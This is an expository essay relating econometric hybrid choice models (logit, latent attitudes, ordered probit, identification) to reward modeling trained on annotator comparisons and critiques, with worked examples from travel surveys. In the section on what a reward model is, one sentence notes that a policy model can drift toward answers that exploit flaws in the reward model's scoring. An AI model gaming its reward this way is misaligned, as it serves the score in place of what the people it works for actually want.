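# Joint models of choices and stated attitudes as a template for reward modeling

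## Choice models, attitude surveys and reward models

A hybrid choice model is a statistical model that jointly explains which option people pick from a list and how the same people answer questions about their attitudes. Economists who study travel, energy use and consumer products have worked on such models since the 1980s. A reward model scores or ranks answers from an AI system. Developers train it on human or AI judgments about which of two answers is better, then use the scores to train other models or to select among their outputs. Some newer training data pair each judgment with a critique, which is free text about what is good or bad in the answers. Like the data for a hybrid choice model, these data combine a choice with a statement from whoever made it.

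When economists have combined choice data with answers to attitude questions, the answers have improved some models, added nothing to others, and sometimes misled the analyst. Whether critiques will affect reward models in the same way depends on how closely reward models resemble the economists' models. The two are most alike in how they model choices, where the mathematics is identical.

### Random utility and the logit formula

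A discrete choice model is a model of the probability that someone picks each option, based on the utility of the options to that person. Utility is just a number that is higher for options the person likes more. The person picks the option with the highest utility, but the analyst can work out only part of it. So the utility of option $i$ has two terms,

$$u_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $v_i$ comes from things the analyst observes, such as price, travel time or income, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else. Since the analyst does not know $\varepsilon_i$, the best available prediction is a probability: the chance that $v_i + \varepsilon_i$ comes out larger than the same sum for every other option. This is the random utility model.

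To get a formula out of it, the analyst has to assume something about $\varepsilon$. If the terms are independent of each other and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of picking option $i$ takes a simple form, the logit:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}.$$

Suppose a commuter can drive, which takes 30 minutes and costs $6, or take the train, which takes 40 minutes and costs $3. If each minute lowers utility by 0.05 and each dollar by 0.3, $v$ is −3.3 for the car and −2.9 for the train, and the logit gives the train a probability of about 60 percent. If the train fare rises to $6, its $v$ drops to −3.8 and the probability falls to 38 percent. With real data, the analyst estimates the weights on minutes and dollars by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

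Adding 100 to both values of $v$ would not change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the values, relative to the spread of the noise $\varepsilon$. At the original fares the gap is 0.4. If $\varepsilon$ were twice as spread out, the same gap would give the train only a 55 percent chance of being chosen.

The psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) had formulas of this kind before economists did, and they took a person's choice to be random in itself. The economist Daniel McFadden, who derived the logit from utility maximization in 1974, instead treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). Both interpretations make sense for people who judge AI answers, since one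 annotator may waver between two answers and two annotators with settled views may disagree.

McFadden tested the method on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, and his team surveyed local travelers while it was still under construction. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. His team's models predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that they had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would ride the bus once BART was running. An accurate overall forecast is therefore only limited evidence that a model correctly describes how people choose.

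### What a reward model is

With only two options, the logit formula simplifies. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers; each plays the part of $v$ above. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons and now the standard model for reward training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that it is a binary logit. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from random utility with Gumbel noise, just as for the commuter. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application in which people compared short clips of an agent's behavior, already treated the reward as a "latent factor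 explaining the human's judgments". It also corrected the formula because, under a pure logit, the chance of picking the worse option shrinks toward zero as the gap grows, but human raters still make some mistakes however obvious the comparison.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the steps in statistical terms. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numerical features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those features. Training uses pairs in which an annotator preferred one answer, and adjusts the network to make the observed preferences more probable. If the preferred answer's score is higher by 0.4, the annotator's choice has a modeled probability of 60 percent,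 and a lead of 2 raises this to 88 percent, so training pushes the scores apart. With the features held fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The main difference from the commuter example is that nobody has chosen the features or knows what most of them stand for.

The finished reward model then stands in for the annotator. A second language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the second model toward answers that score well. Developers penalize the second model for moving far from its starting point, because it can otherwise drift toward answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. This use is a harder test than McFadden's railway was. A travel model that has the motives wrong may still forecast well while conditions stay roughly the same, but training against a reward model changes the answers it has to score.

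Researchers have begun to borrow more than the basic formula from choice models. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the random-utility structure but drops the assumption that a logit curve links reward differences to choice probabilities. This refines how choices are modeled. Much earlier, econometricians had also looked for information outside the choices, such as stated attitudes.

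### Why economists asked about attitudes

To explain behavior that simple utility models miss, McFadden proposed that people act on their perceptions, which depend on context and can be unstable. Choices alone are poor evidence of perceptions and attitudes, so the obvious remedy is to ask people about them. In *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train call this "just asking".

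An attitude question typically presents a statement and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Walker (2007), in *Measuring Unobservables in Behavioral Models*, describes a survey of US airline passengers with 14 such statements, including that the respondent enjoys having extra time at airports and doesn't mind rushing if it means getting in earlier. Walker hypothesized that some travelers choose longer connections because of their attitudes to risk and rushing and how far they trust airlines to sell connections people can make. Airlines had assumed that every added minute of connection time loses them customers. In the fitted model, the value of spare time between flights depended on a traveler's aversion to rushing, which was more common among business travelers and people with checked bags.

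Aversion to rushing is a latent variable, which is a quantity, such as an attitude or a perceived quality, that the analyst cannot observe and infers from its effects. The ratings are indicators, observed answers that reflect the latent variable with error. *Estimating hybrid choice models with Biogeme* (Bierlaire, Ben-Akiva and Walker, 2026), a guide to current software for these models, uses the example of a patient who rates pain from 0 to 10. The pain is the latent variable and the rating is an indicator.

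Indicators differ in how much they are worth. In another of Walker's studies, with 468 observations from the Bay Area, ten statements served to measure concern for the environment. Agreement that environmental protection costs too much moved strongly with the latent variable, in the negative direction, with a coefficient of −1.13. For preferring an electric or other clean car to giving up driving the coefficient was only 0.19, which is unsurprising, since both a committed environmentalist and a committed driver could agree with it. (Coefficients of this kind are called loadings.)

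Putting attitude ratings directly into the utility formula, next to price and travel time, causes two problems. A rating is a noisy measure of the attitude, so its weight in the formula would be distorted, and a forecaster has no ratings for people outside the survey. A latent variable model handles both problems by estimating the attitude from the ratings and from ordinary facts about the person. McFadden (1986), in *The Choice Theory Approach to Market Research*, described how to combine choice models with attitude scales in a single latent variable system. Train, McFadden and Goett (1987), in *Consumer Attitudes and Voluntary Rate Schedules for Public Utilities*, applied the idea to households that could choose between a flat price for electricity and one that varied with the time of day. Their model included attitudes to energy conservation as latent explanatory variables, with survey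 answers as the indicators.

The name "hybrid choice model" spread with *Hybrid Choice Models*, a 2002 paper by Ben-Akiva, McFadden and colleagues. The paper proposed combining "hard information", such as income, with "soft information", such as answers about risk attitudes or self-control, to explain behavior that otherwise looks irrational. It reports that in one study of travel mode choice, latent perceptions of comfort and convenience gave a richer account of the decision but did not significantly improve the model's fit. In a study of household investments, however, the latent variable model predicted better than one that used proxy variables directly.

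### Critiques as the counterpart

AI developers collect similar data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers on a scale from one being "much better" to the other being "much better", and justified their choice in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, which partly explains why agreement in the resulting data is very high. A choice modeler would hesitate to filter the data this way, since some of the discarded disagreement may reflect real differences in what people value.

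Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a worried user's question about a tax deadline, picks one, and writes a sentence explaining why. Answer 1 gives the correct date in five words. Answer 2 is warm and reassuring but gets the date wrong. An annotator who picks answer 2 may have missed the error, or may have seen it and cared more about the tone. The choice is the same in both cases, but the written explanation might help tell them apart. "Kinder, though the date looks off" suggests that the annotator cared more about the tone, while "more complete and helpful" suggests that the annotator missed the error.

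The parts line up with Walker's airline study as follows.

| | Airline study | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variables, $x$ | fare, connection time, traveler's income | the prompt and the two answers |
| Latent variable, $z$ | aversion to rushing | how accurate and how warm each answer seems to the annotator |
| Indicator, $m$ | agreement with statements about airports | the critique |
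| Utility or reward, $u$ | utility of an itinerary | value of an answer to the annotator |
| Choice | the itinerary picked | the answer picked |

The third row is only a loose match. In an attitude survey, everyone responds to the same statements about their general outlook. A critique is free text about one pair of answers, and the annotator decides what to mention. An annotator who does not mention tone may have no view on it, or may have thought it too obvious to write down.

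Human critiques are also scarce, because they are expensive to collect. To improve generative reward models, which write their own critique before stating a preference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained on 60,000 comparisons, only 12,000 of which came with a human critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30 percent of the correct verdicts from several such models, including leading models of 2025, came with a flawed critique. In one case, the model and the human annotator both preferred the first of two accounts of the French Revolution. The annotator chose it because the second contained errors, but the model called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if it resembled the human one, which assumes that the annotator's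 critique gives good reasons for the preference. Econometricians have learned not to assume that about survey answers.

### What the data can and cannot settle

Econometricians call a model identified if no two settings of its parameters would produce the same pattern of observable data. If a model is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind does not help determine which setting is correct. This is sometimes harmless. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards, so scores of 1 and 3 fit the data as well as 101 and 103, and the analyst can fix the zero point by convention.

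In the tax example, suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the warm answer with the wrong date. Most of them may have overlooked the error, or they may have noticed it and not minded much. More judgments of the same pair would make the 70 percent more certain but would not show which explanation is right. Pairs that differ only in the error would give the total effect of errors on choices, but that effect depends on both how often annotators notice errors and how much they mind them. The distinction matters because annotators who overlook errors need time and a way to check facts, while those who do not mind them need different instructions, or else the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward should follow.

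Critiques might supply the missing information, as attitude answers were meant to, or they might only appear to. Ben-Akiva and colleagues warned that, because of rounding errors, software will often return estimates for an unidentified model without checking whether they mean anything. This raises the questions of whether reward models trained on comparisons plus critiques face the same limits as hybrid choice models and, where they do, whether their developers can use the same fixes.

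## How the joint model is built and estimated

Which fixes carry over depends on the hybrid choice model's three equations, how they combine into one probability, and how software estimates the coefficients. Bierlaire and colleagues fit several versions of the model to a Swiss travel survey, and the example is small enough to follow in full. CarPostal, the public transport operator of the Swiss postal service, commissioned the 2009–2010 survey to learn how people travel in thinly populated areas. After cleaning, 889 observations remain, all from employed people. Each records whether someone made a round of trips by public transport, by car or by a "slow mode" such as walking. The respondents also rated their agreement with a long list of statements, and the model uses nine of these.

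### The three equations

With $x$ for the observed variables, $z$ for the latent variable, $m$ for the survey answers and $u$ for utility, as before, and leaving out constants, the model is

$$z = Ax + \nu, \qquad m = Dz + \eta, \qquad u = Bx + \Gamma z + \varepsilon.$$

The capital letters are coefficients that the analyst has to estimate, and $\nu$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are random terms.

The structural equation relates the latent variable $z$ to observed facts and a random term $\nu$. In the Swiss example, $z$ is a "car-centric attitude", and the facts are whether the person is a top manager, has higher education, has little education, had car-oriented parents, and went to school by car. Higher education lowers the attitude by 0.54 and car-oriented parents raise it by 0.24, while the other three facts make no clear difference. A graduate without car-oriented parents therefore scores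 0.78 lower than someone with a middling education and car-oriented parents. The standard deviation of $\nu$ is 1.00, so the five facts leave most of the variation in the attitude unexplained.

The equation for $m$ is the measurement equation, and each of the nine statements has its own, with its own loading $D$. An attitude has no natural unit, so Bierlaire and colleagues fix the loading at −1 for the statement that fuel prices should rise to reduce congestion and air pollution. One more unit of the attitude then means one point less agreement with that statement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The loading is −0.60 for wanting more public transport even if it means higher taxes, and 0.53 for finding public transport difficult with children. The statement most weakly related to the attitude, that the pleasure of having something beautiful lies in showing it, has a loading of 0.09, which is not clearly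 different from zero.

The equation for $u$ is the random utility model with one extra term. In the Swiss model the attitude affects only the utility of driving:

$$u_{\text{car}} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{hours} - \text{cost in francs} + \gamma z + \varepsilon.$$

Because the cost has a coefficient of −1, every other coefficient is an amount in Swiss francs. In a plain logit without the attitude, an hour in the car is as bad as paying 26 francs, and an hour on public transport is as bad as paying 12. A separate scale factor, 0.078, converts francs into choice probabilities. With two options, for example, a 10-franc advantage gives the better one a 69 percent chance of being chosen. The analyst mainly wants to know $\gamma$, the number of francs by which one unit of the attitude makes driving more attractive.

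Substituting the structural equation into the choice equation removes $z$:

$$u = (B + \Gamma A)x + \Gamma\nu + \varepsilon.$$

This is the reduced form, and $T = B + \Gamma A$ is its combined coefficient. The facts in $x$ can affect the choice directly, through $B$, or by way of the attitude, through $\Gamma A$. The part of the attitude that the facts do not predict, $\Gamma\nu$, becomes extra noise in the choice. The answers $m$ do not appear in this equation. In a hybrid choice model, agreeing with a statement about fuel prices is evidence of an attitude that makes someone drive less, but the agreement itself does not affect their driving. Similarly, an annotator's critique would be evidence about how serious a wrong date seemed, but would not itself add to the value of an answer.

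### Five-point answers

The equation $m = Dz + \eta$ treats an answer as a continuous number. Respondents can choose only whole numbers from 1 to 5, however, and the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may be larger or smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The ordered probit model deals with both problems. It assumes that the person has a continuous underlying response, $m^* = Dz + \eta$, with normally distributed $\eta$. Four thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, divide the range of this response into five intervals, and the person reports the interval it falls in. The probability of answer $k$ is then

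$$P(m = k \mid z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - Dz}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - Dz}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $a$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\eta$, and the outermost thresholds, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_5$, are minus and plus infinity.

In the Swiss ordered probit, the four thresholds are −0.84, −0.08, 0.08 and 0.84. For the fuel price statement, $D$ is −1 and $\sigma$ is 1, which gives these probabilities for people with an attitude of 0 and of 1:

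| Answer on fuel prices | Attitude 0 | Attitude 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 20% | 56% |
| 2, disagree | 27% | 26% |
| 3, neutral | 7% | 4% |
| 4, agree | 27% | 11% |
| 5, strongly agree | 20% | 3% |

The neutral interval is only 0.17 wide, compared with 0.76 each for "agree" and "disagree". A model with continuous answers would make all the steps equal. Bierlaire and colleagues simplify differently, by giving all nine statements the same thresholds, which are symmetric around zero. This leaves only two threshold parameters to estimate, but it assumes that people use the scale in the same way for every statement. The ordered logit model is the same except that $\eta$ follows a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape.

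### The joint likelihood

To estimate all the parameters by maximum likelihood, the analyst needs the joint probability of a person's choice and nine survey answers. The calculation is easiest to follow when the latent variable has only two values.

Take the annotators in the tax example, where answer 1 is curt but correct and answer 2 is warm but wrong. Suppose half of them notice the error. Of those who notice, 80 percent pick answer 1 and 70 percent mention an error in their critique. Of those who do not notice, 30 percent pick answer 1 and nobody mentions an error. The probability that an annotator picks answer 1 and also mentions an error is

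$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \; + \; 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0 = 0.28.$$

Overall, 55 percent pick answer 1 and 35 percent mention an error. If choices and critiques were independent, only 19 percent would do both. In the model, the latent variable accounts for all of the excess over 19 percent, because noticing the error makes both more likely.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 assumes conditional independence, meaning that choice and indicators are unrelated among people with the same latent and observed variables. Here, it means that 70 percent of those who noticed the error mention it, whichever answer they picked. This could easily be false, because someone who noticed the wrong date and still preferred the warm answer might not mention the date to avoid looking careless.

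An attitude can take any value, so the sum over two groups becomes an integral. For a person with choice $y$ and answers $m_1, \dots, m_9$, the joint likelihood is

$$L = \int P(y \mid x, z)\,\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{9} P(m_k \mid z)\Big]\, f(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

The choice probability $P(y \mid x, z)$ is a logit, each $P(m_k \mid z)$ comes from a measurement equation, and $f(z \mid x)$ is the normal distribution of the attitude given by the structural equation. Multiplying these terms inside the integral requires the answers to be conditionally independent of one another as well as of the choice. Two of the Swiss statements are that there should be more public transport and that buses make a city more welcoming. People who simply like buses may agree with both, whatever they think of cars, and the model would then count one piece of evidence twice.

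Bayes' rule gives another way to write the same likelihood:

$$L = P(m \mid x) \int P(y \mid x, z)\, f(z \mid x, m)\, dz.$$

The integral now averages the choice probability over the attitudes that are plausible for this person given both the five facts and their answers. With the estimates that Bierlaire and colleagues report for continuous answers, knowing all nine answers reduces the standard deviation of a person's attitude from 1.00 to about 0.58, which removes two-thirds of the variance.

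No formula gives the integral exactly, because it combines a logit curve with normal distributions. The software approximates it by simulation:

1. For each person, draw a random value of $\nu$ and add it to $Ax$, which gives one possible attitude.
2. Work out how probable the person's actual choice and each of their actual answers would be with that attitude, and multiply these probabilities.
3. Repeat this for many draws and average the products.
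4. Take the logarithm of the average and add up the results for everyone in the sample.
5. Change the coefficients to increase the total, keeping the same underlying random numbers, and start again until it stops rising.

Bierlaire and colleagues use 50,000 draws, so a single pass through the 889 observations requires computing 44 million products. The plain logit took 1.4 seconds to estimate, the joint model with continuous answers an hour and a half, and the joint model with ordered probit almost four hours. Estimation is faster with fewer draws, but Bierlaire and colleagues advise against interpreting the results.

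### Estimating in sequence or jointly

The analyst can avoid most of this work by estimating the model in two steps. The first fits the structural and measurement equations to the facts and the answers, without using the choices. The second treats those results as known and fits only the choice equation. In the Swiss example, the second step took less than a minute.

Sequential estimation gives a $\gamma$ of 3.80 francs per unit of attitude, with a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence of any effect. Joint estimation gives 9.79, with a p-value below one in a million. After scaling, one more unit of attitude multiplies the odds of driving rather than taking public transport by 1.35 in the sequential version and by 2.04 in the joint version. The coefficients for time and distance barely change. Bierlaire and colleagues conclude that joint estimation reveals a stronger relationship between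 attitudes and behavior, but the two versions differ in several other ways that make this conclusion less secure.

Most importantly, the second step of this sequential version carries over only the structural parameters, which are the effects of the five facts and the spread of $\nu$. It doesn't use the nine answers again, so two people with the same education, job, parents and school journey get the same distribution of attitudes, even if one strongly favored more expensive fuel and the other strongly opposed it. In the notation above, the second step averages over $f(z \mid x)$, while the joint model averages over $f(z \mid x, m)$. The sequential estimate of $\gamma$ therefore rests on such things as whether graduates drive less than other people facing similar times and costs, which is weak evidence when the five facts predict so little of the attitude.

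The sequential script also treats driving as an option for everyone, while the scripts for the plain logit and the joint models exclude it for people who have no car available. The sequential script omits the constant of the structural equation too, but this is harmless because the constant in the utility of driving makes up for it.

The p-values are not comparable either, because the two tables use different formulas for the standard errors. The sequential table uses robust standard errors, which allow for some kinds of error in the model. The joint table uses the BHHH (Berndt, Hall, Hall and Hausman) formula, which assumes the model is correct. The standard error for an hour of driving falls from 9.01 in the sequential table to 4.71 in the joint table, although statements about fuel taxes and buses can provide little information about the value of an hour. Most of that fall probably comes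 from the change of formula. If the standard error of $\gamma$ shrank in the same proportion for the same reason, the joint estimate would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, rather than the 5.0 in the table. The sequential standard error is also flawed, because it ignores the uncertainty left over from the first step.

Finally, the log-likelihood is −508.6 for the plain logit, −507.6 for the sequential model and −13,512.6 for the joint model. The joint model's figure is much lower because it covers the answers to nine statements as well as the choices, and each additional observation normally lowers the total. It does not mean that the joint model fits the choices worse. For a fair comparison, one can add the log-likelihood of the attitude model on its own (−13,030.0) to that of the plain logit. The sum, −13,538.6, is what the joint model would reach if $\gamma$ were zero. Allowing $\gamma$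 to differ from zero adds one parameter and improves the log-likelihood by 26.0, while an improvement of 1.9 would be enough for significance at the 5 percent level. This test uses neither formula for the standard errors, and both sides of the comparison exclude driving for people without a car. The result is good evidence that the attitude answers and the choices are related, though it does not show that the joint model would predict new choices any better.

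It is harder to settle why the answers and choices are related. If the model were correct, the sequential and joint estimates would approach the same value as the sample grew. They differ by 6 francs, or 2.6 times the sequential standard error. Chance and the difference in car availability may explain part of the gap. Driving every day may also lead people to resent fuel taxes. The joint model would count that as an effect of attitude on driving. The sequential version is less exposed to this mistake because it never compares a person's answers with the same person's choice. Bierlaire and colleagues caution that joint results are "not automatically more behaviorally valid".

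Other sequential methods do use each person's answers. The analyst can compute an attitude score from them and put it into the utility formula as if it were exact. Bhat and Dubey (2014), in *A New Estimation Approach to Integrate Latent Psychological Constructs in Choice Modeling*, point out that this is generally inconsistent, meaning that the estimates do not approach the true values even in very large samples. The part of the attitude that the score misses adds to the noise in the choice equation, which makes a logit model's coefficients smaller. Bahamonde-Birke and Ortúzar (2014), in *Is sequential estimation a suitable second best*, studied a correction for the resulting bias. It worked acceptably when the latent variable varied little compared with the noise in the choice, but they could not guarantee good results when it varied a lot. In the joint Swiss model, one standard deviation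 of $\nu$ shifts the scaled utility of driving by 0.73, while the noise in each option's utility has a standard deviation of 1.28, so the attitude adds less variation than the noise but still a non-negligible amount.

### The ordered versions

The figure of 9.79 comes from a joint model that treats the answers as continuous. With ordered logit, $\gamma$ is 5.30, and with ordered probit it is 8.20. The attitude might seem to matter less once the model respects the five-point scale, and Bierlaire and colleagues do remark that the ordered logit coefficient is smaller. The attitude has a different unit in each version, however. Multiplying $\gamma$ by the standard deviation of $\nu$ puts the results on a common footing:

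| Version | $\gamma$, francs per unit | Standard deviation of $\nu$ | Francs per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, continuous answers | 3.80 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| Joint, continuous answers | 9.79 | 1.02 | 10.0 |
| Joint, ordered logit | 5.30 | 2.13 | 11.3 |
| Joint, ordered probit | 8.20 | 1.34 | 11.0 |

The three joint versions estimate nearly the same effect, though it is slightly larger in the two ordered versions than in the continuous one. How the model treats the five-point scale matters much less here than whether the answers and choices enter the same likelihood. The ordered logit and ordered probit models have the same number of parameters and describe the same data, so their log-likelihoods can be compared. The ordered logit fits better, with a log-likelihood 27.5 higher. Neither log-likelihood can be compared with that of the continuous version, which assigns each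 answer a probability density instead of a probability.

### Other ways to estimate the model

Simulation becomes harder with every latent variable, because each one adds a dimension to the integral. A grid with 20 values per variable would need 400 points for two latent variables and 3.2 million for five. Random draws scale better than a grid, but Bhat and Dubey wrote in 2014 that a single run typically took about a day and often failed to converge. They thought this was why most researchers used only a few latent variables. A model of annotators could easily need several, such as how accurate, how warm and how complete an answer seems.

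Bhat and Dubey propose replacing the logit with a probit, in which the noise $\varepsilon$ in the utilities is also normally distributed. Sums of normal variables are normal, so the utilities and the underlying responses to the statements then follow one joint normal distribution, whose means and covariances can be written down directly. This removes the integral over the latent variables but leaves an integral with one dimension for each ordinal answer and one for each option beyond the first. For the Swiss survey that would be 9 + 2 = 11 dimensions, far worse than the single dimension of the logit version.

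To avoid computing this integral, Bhat and Dubey maximize a substitute for the likelihood. They take the answers and the choice two at a time and multiply the probabilities of the pairs. Nine statements would give 36 pairs of answers, plus nine pairs of an answer and the choice. The estimates still approach the true values as the sample grows. On simulated data with 500 to 2,000 observations, the method recovered the parameters well and converged in 30 to 80 minutes. The method is most useful when a model has many latent variables, since their number no longer affects the size of the integral.

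Expectation-maximization keeps the logit but breaks the estimation into simpler tasks. The analyst starts with a guess at the coefficients and calculates how probable each value of the attitude is for each person, given their choice and answers. In the second step, the analyst treats those values as observed, weighted by their probabilities, and re-estimates the equations. The two steps alternate until the coefficients stop changing. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm to Estimate the Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model* reports that the second step consists of three familiar problems: a weighted linear regression, a weighted choice model and a weighted model of ordinal answers. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm recovered the true coefficients. Maximum simulated likelihood may fail to do so, especially with data from a single point in time.

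A simpler approach skips joint estimation. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (Vij and Hess, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates a latent class model from the choices alone. The model divides people into a few classes with different preferences. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each person belongs to each class, and these probabilities are used as weights to average the answers to each attitude question within each class.

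They applied the method to 996 Australian employees, each of whom chose eight times between two job offers that differed in pay and in the freedom to work from home, and identified four classes. Classes 3 and 4 valued the option to work from home on some days at about $4,200 and $25,700 a year. Classes 1 and 2, just over half the sample, put no clear value on it, and their stated attitudes suggested different reasons. Members of class 1 expected smaller gains in productivity and well-being than those in classes 3 and 4. Members of class 2 worried more about relations at work. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that working from home would harm the relationship with their supervisor was 4.69, against 3.57 in class 3 and 3.32 in class 4.

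The method is quick, and a mistaken model of the attitudes cannot distort the estimated preferences, because the answers are used only after the preferences are estimated. Vij and Hess present it as a complement to hybrid choice models and warn that it describes associations. It does not correct for errors in the answers or for unobserved traits that affect both attitudes and choices. This matters for class 2, whose members agreed more than those of class 1 with all thirteen statements, favorable and unfavorable alike, and whose choices did not respond clearly even to pay. They may have worried about their supervisors, as Vij and Hess suggest, but people who clicked through the survey without reading it would have produced much the same pattern.

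## Identification: what the data can and cannot fix

Before trusting estimates from a joint model, an analyst should check that the model is identified. To define this exactly, write $\theta$ for the full list of a model's parameters, and $p(y, m \mid x; \theta)$ for the probability that someone with observed facts $x$ makes choice $y$ and gives answers $m$. The model is identified if

$$p(y, m \mid x; \theta_1) = p(y, m \mid x; \theta_2)\ \text{ for all } y, m, x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

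An analyst would know these probabilities exactly only with an unlimited sample, so the definition does not depend on sample size. It also applies to each parameter separately. In a hybrid choice model, for example, the combined coefficient $T$ is often identified even when its components $B$ and $\Gamma$ are not.

Identification problems come in three kinds. First, an attitude has no natural unit, so its coefficients are undetermined until the analyst picks one, but the choice doesn't affect how well the model fits. Second, parameter values that fit the data equally well can describe different people, such as annotators who overlook errors and annotators who don't mind them, and no convention can decide between those. Third, a model that is identified in theory may still fail in practice because the sample is too small or too uniform for the likelihood to have a clear peak.

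### Arbitrary units and origins

Suppose annotators pick one of the two answers about the tax deadline and also rate, on a continuous scale, how serious the wrong date is. The latent variable $z$ is how serious the error seems to them. The observed fact $x$ is 1 for annotators who have worked in tax and 0 for everyone else. Let $u$ now stand for the utility of the correct, curt answer minus that of the warm, wrong one, so that an annotator picks the correct answer when $u$ is positive. With constants included, here are two possible sets of parameters:

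| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness, apart from $\nu$ | $0 + 1x$ | $10 + 2x$ |
| Standard deviation of $\nu$ | 1 | 2 |
| Rating, apart from $\eta$ | $3 + 1z$ | $-2 + 0.5z$ |
| Utility difference, apart from $\varepsilon$ | $0 + 1z$ | $-5 + 0.5z$ |

The noise terms $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same in both sets. The average tax worker has a seriousness of 1 in set 1 and 12 in set 2, but the expected rating is 4 and the expected utility difference is 1 in both. A value of $\nu$ one standard deviation above average also adds one point to the rating and one unit to the utility difference in both. Every combination of choice and rating therefore has the same probability under either set, so no data could distinguish them. The seriousness scale in set 2 has a different zero point and units half as large, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature.

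If the analyst does not fix the scale of a latent variable, the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a peak. Bierlaire and colleagues warn that standard errors are then unreliable and the search for a maximum may be unstable. They recommend the reference-indicator rule, which sets the intercept of one indicator per latent variable to 0 and its loading to 1 or −1. Here the rule gives $m = z + \eta$, so seriousness is measured in rating points. Applied to set 1, the rule moves the constant of 3 from the rating equation to the equation for $z$ and changes the constant in the utility difference to −3. Nothing else changes. The sign of the loading determines the direction of the scale, which is why the Swiss model uses −1 for the fuel price statement.

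Each latent variable needs exactly these two restrictions. Also fixing a second indicator's intercept would impose an assumption about how people answer, which could be false. Bhat and Dubey set the unit differently, by fixing the variance of $\nu$ at 1 and estimating every loading.

Five-point answers need two further normalizations, because the underlying response $m^*$ has no natural origin or unit. Adding the same constant to the response and all its thresholds leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the response, the thresholds and the noise. In the Swiss ordered probit, thresholds of ±0.08 and ±0.84 with a noise standard deviation of 1 fit exactly as well as thresholds of ±0.16 and ±1.68 with a standard deviation of 2, provided the intercepts and loadings double too. Analysts usually set one threshold to zero to fix the origin and the standard deviation of $\eta$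 to 1 to fix the unit.

The number of normalizations needed depends on how many separate sets of thresholds the model has. Nine statements need nine pairs of normalizations if each has its own thresholds, but only one pair if they share thresholds, as in the Swiss model. With shared thresholds, setting all nine noise terms to the same size would not only choose a unit but also assume that people answer every statement equally reliably.

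The symmetric thresholds of the Swiss model are partly a normalization and partly an assumption. Symmetry imposes two restrictions, but only one is needed to fix the origin. The other makes the intervals for "agree" and "disagree" equally wide, which may not match how people use the scale.

### Four unknowns, three equations

Fixing the units does not settle everything. Take the simplest hybrid model, with one latent variable, one observed fact and one continuous rating whose loading is 1. Vij and Walker (2016), in *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models are latently useful*, work out what such models can identify from the variances and covariances of the observed data. Pretend for a moment that the analyst could observe the utility difference $u$ directly. A large sample would then reveal four quantities:

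$$\begin{aligned}
\text{effect of } x \text{ on } m &= A \\
\text{effect of } x \text{ on } u &= B + \Gamma A = T \\
\operatorname{var}(m \mid x) &= \sigma_\nu^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 \\
\operatorname{cov}(u, m \mid x) &= \Gamma \sigma_\nu^2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma_\nu^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ are the variances of $\nu$ and $\eta$. The gap between the average ratings of tax workers and other annotators gives $A$. That leaves only three equations for four unknowns: $B$, $\Gamma$ and the two variances. The variance of $u$ among people with the same $x$ does not help, because it equals $\Gamma^2\sigma_\nu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which adds another unknown, the variance of $\varepsilon$.

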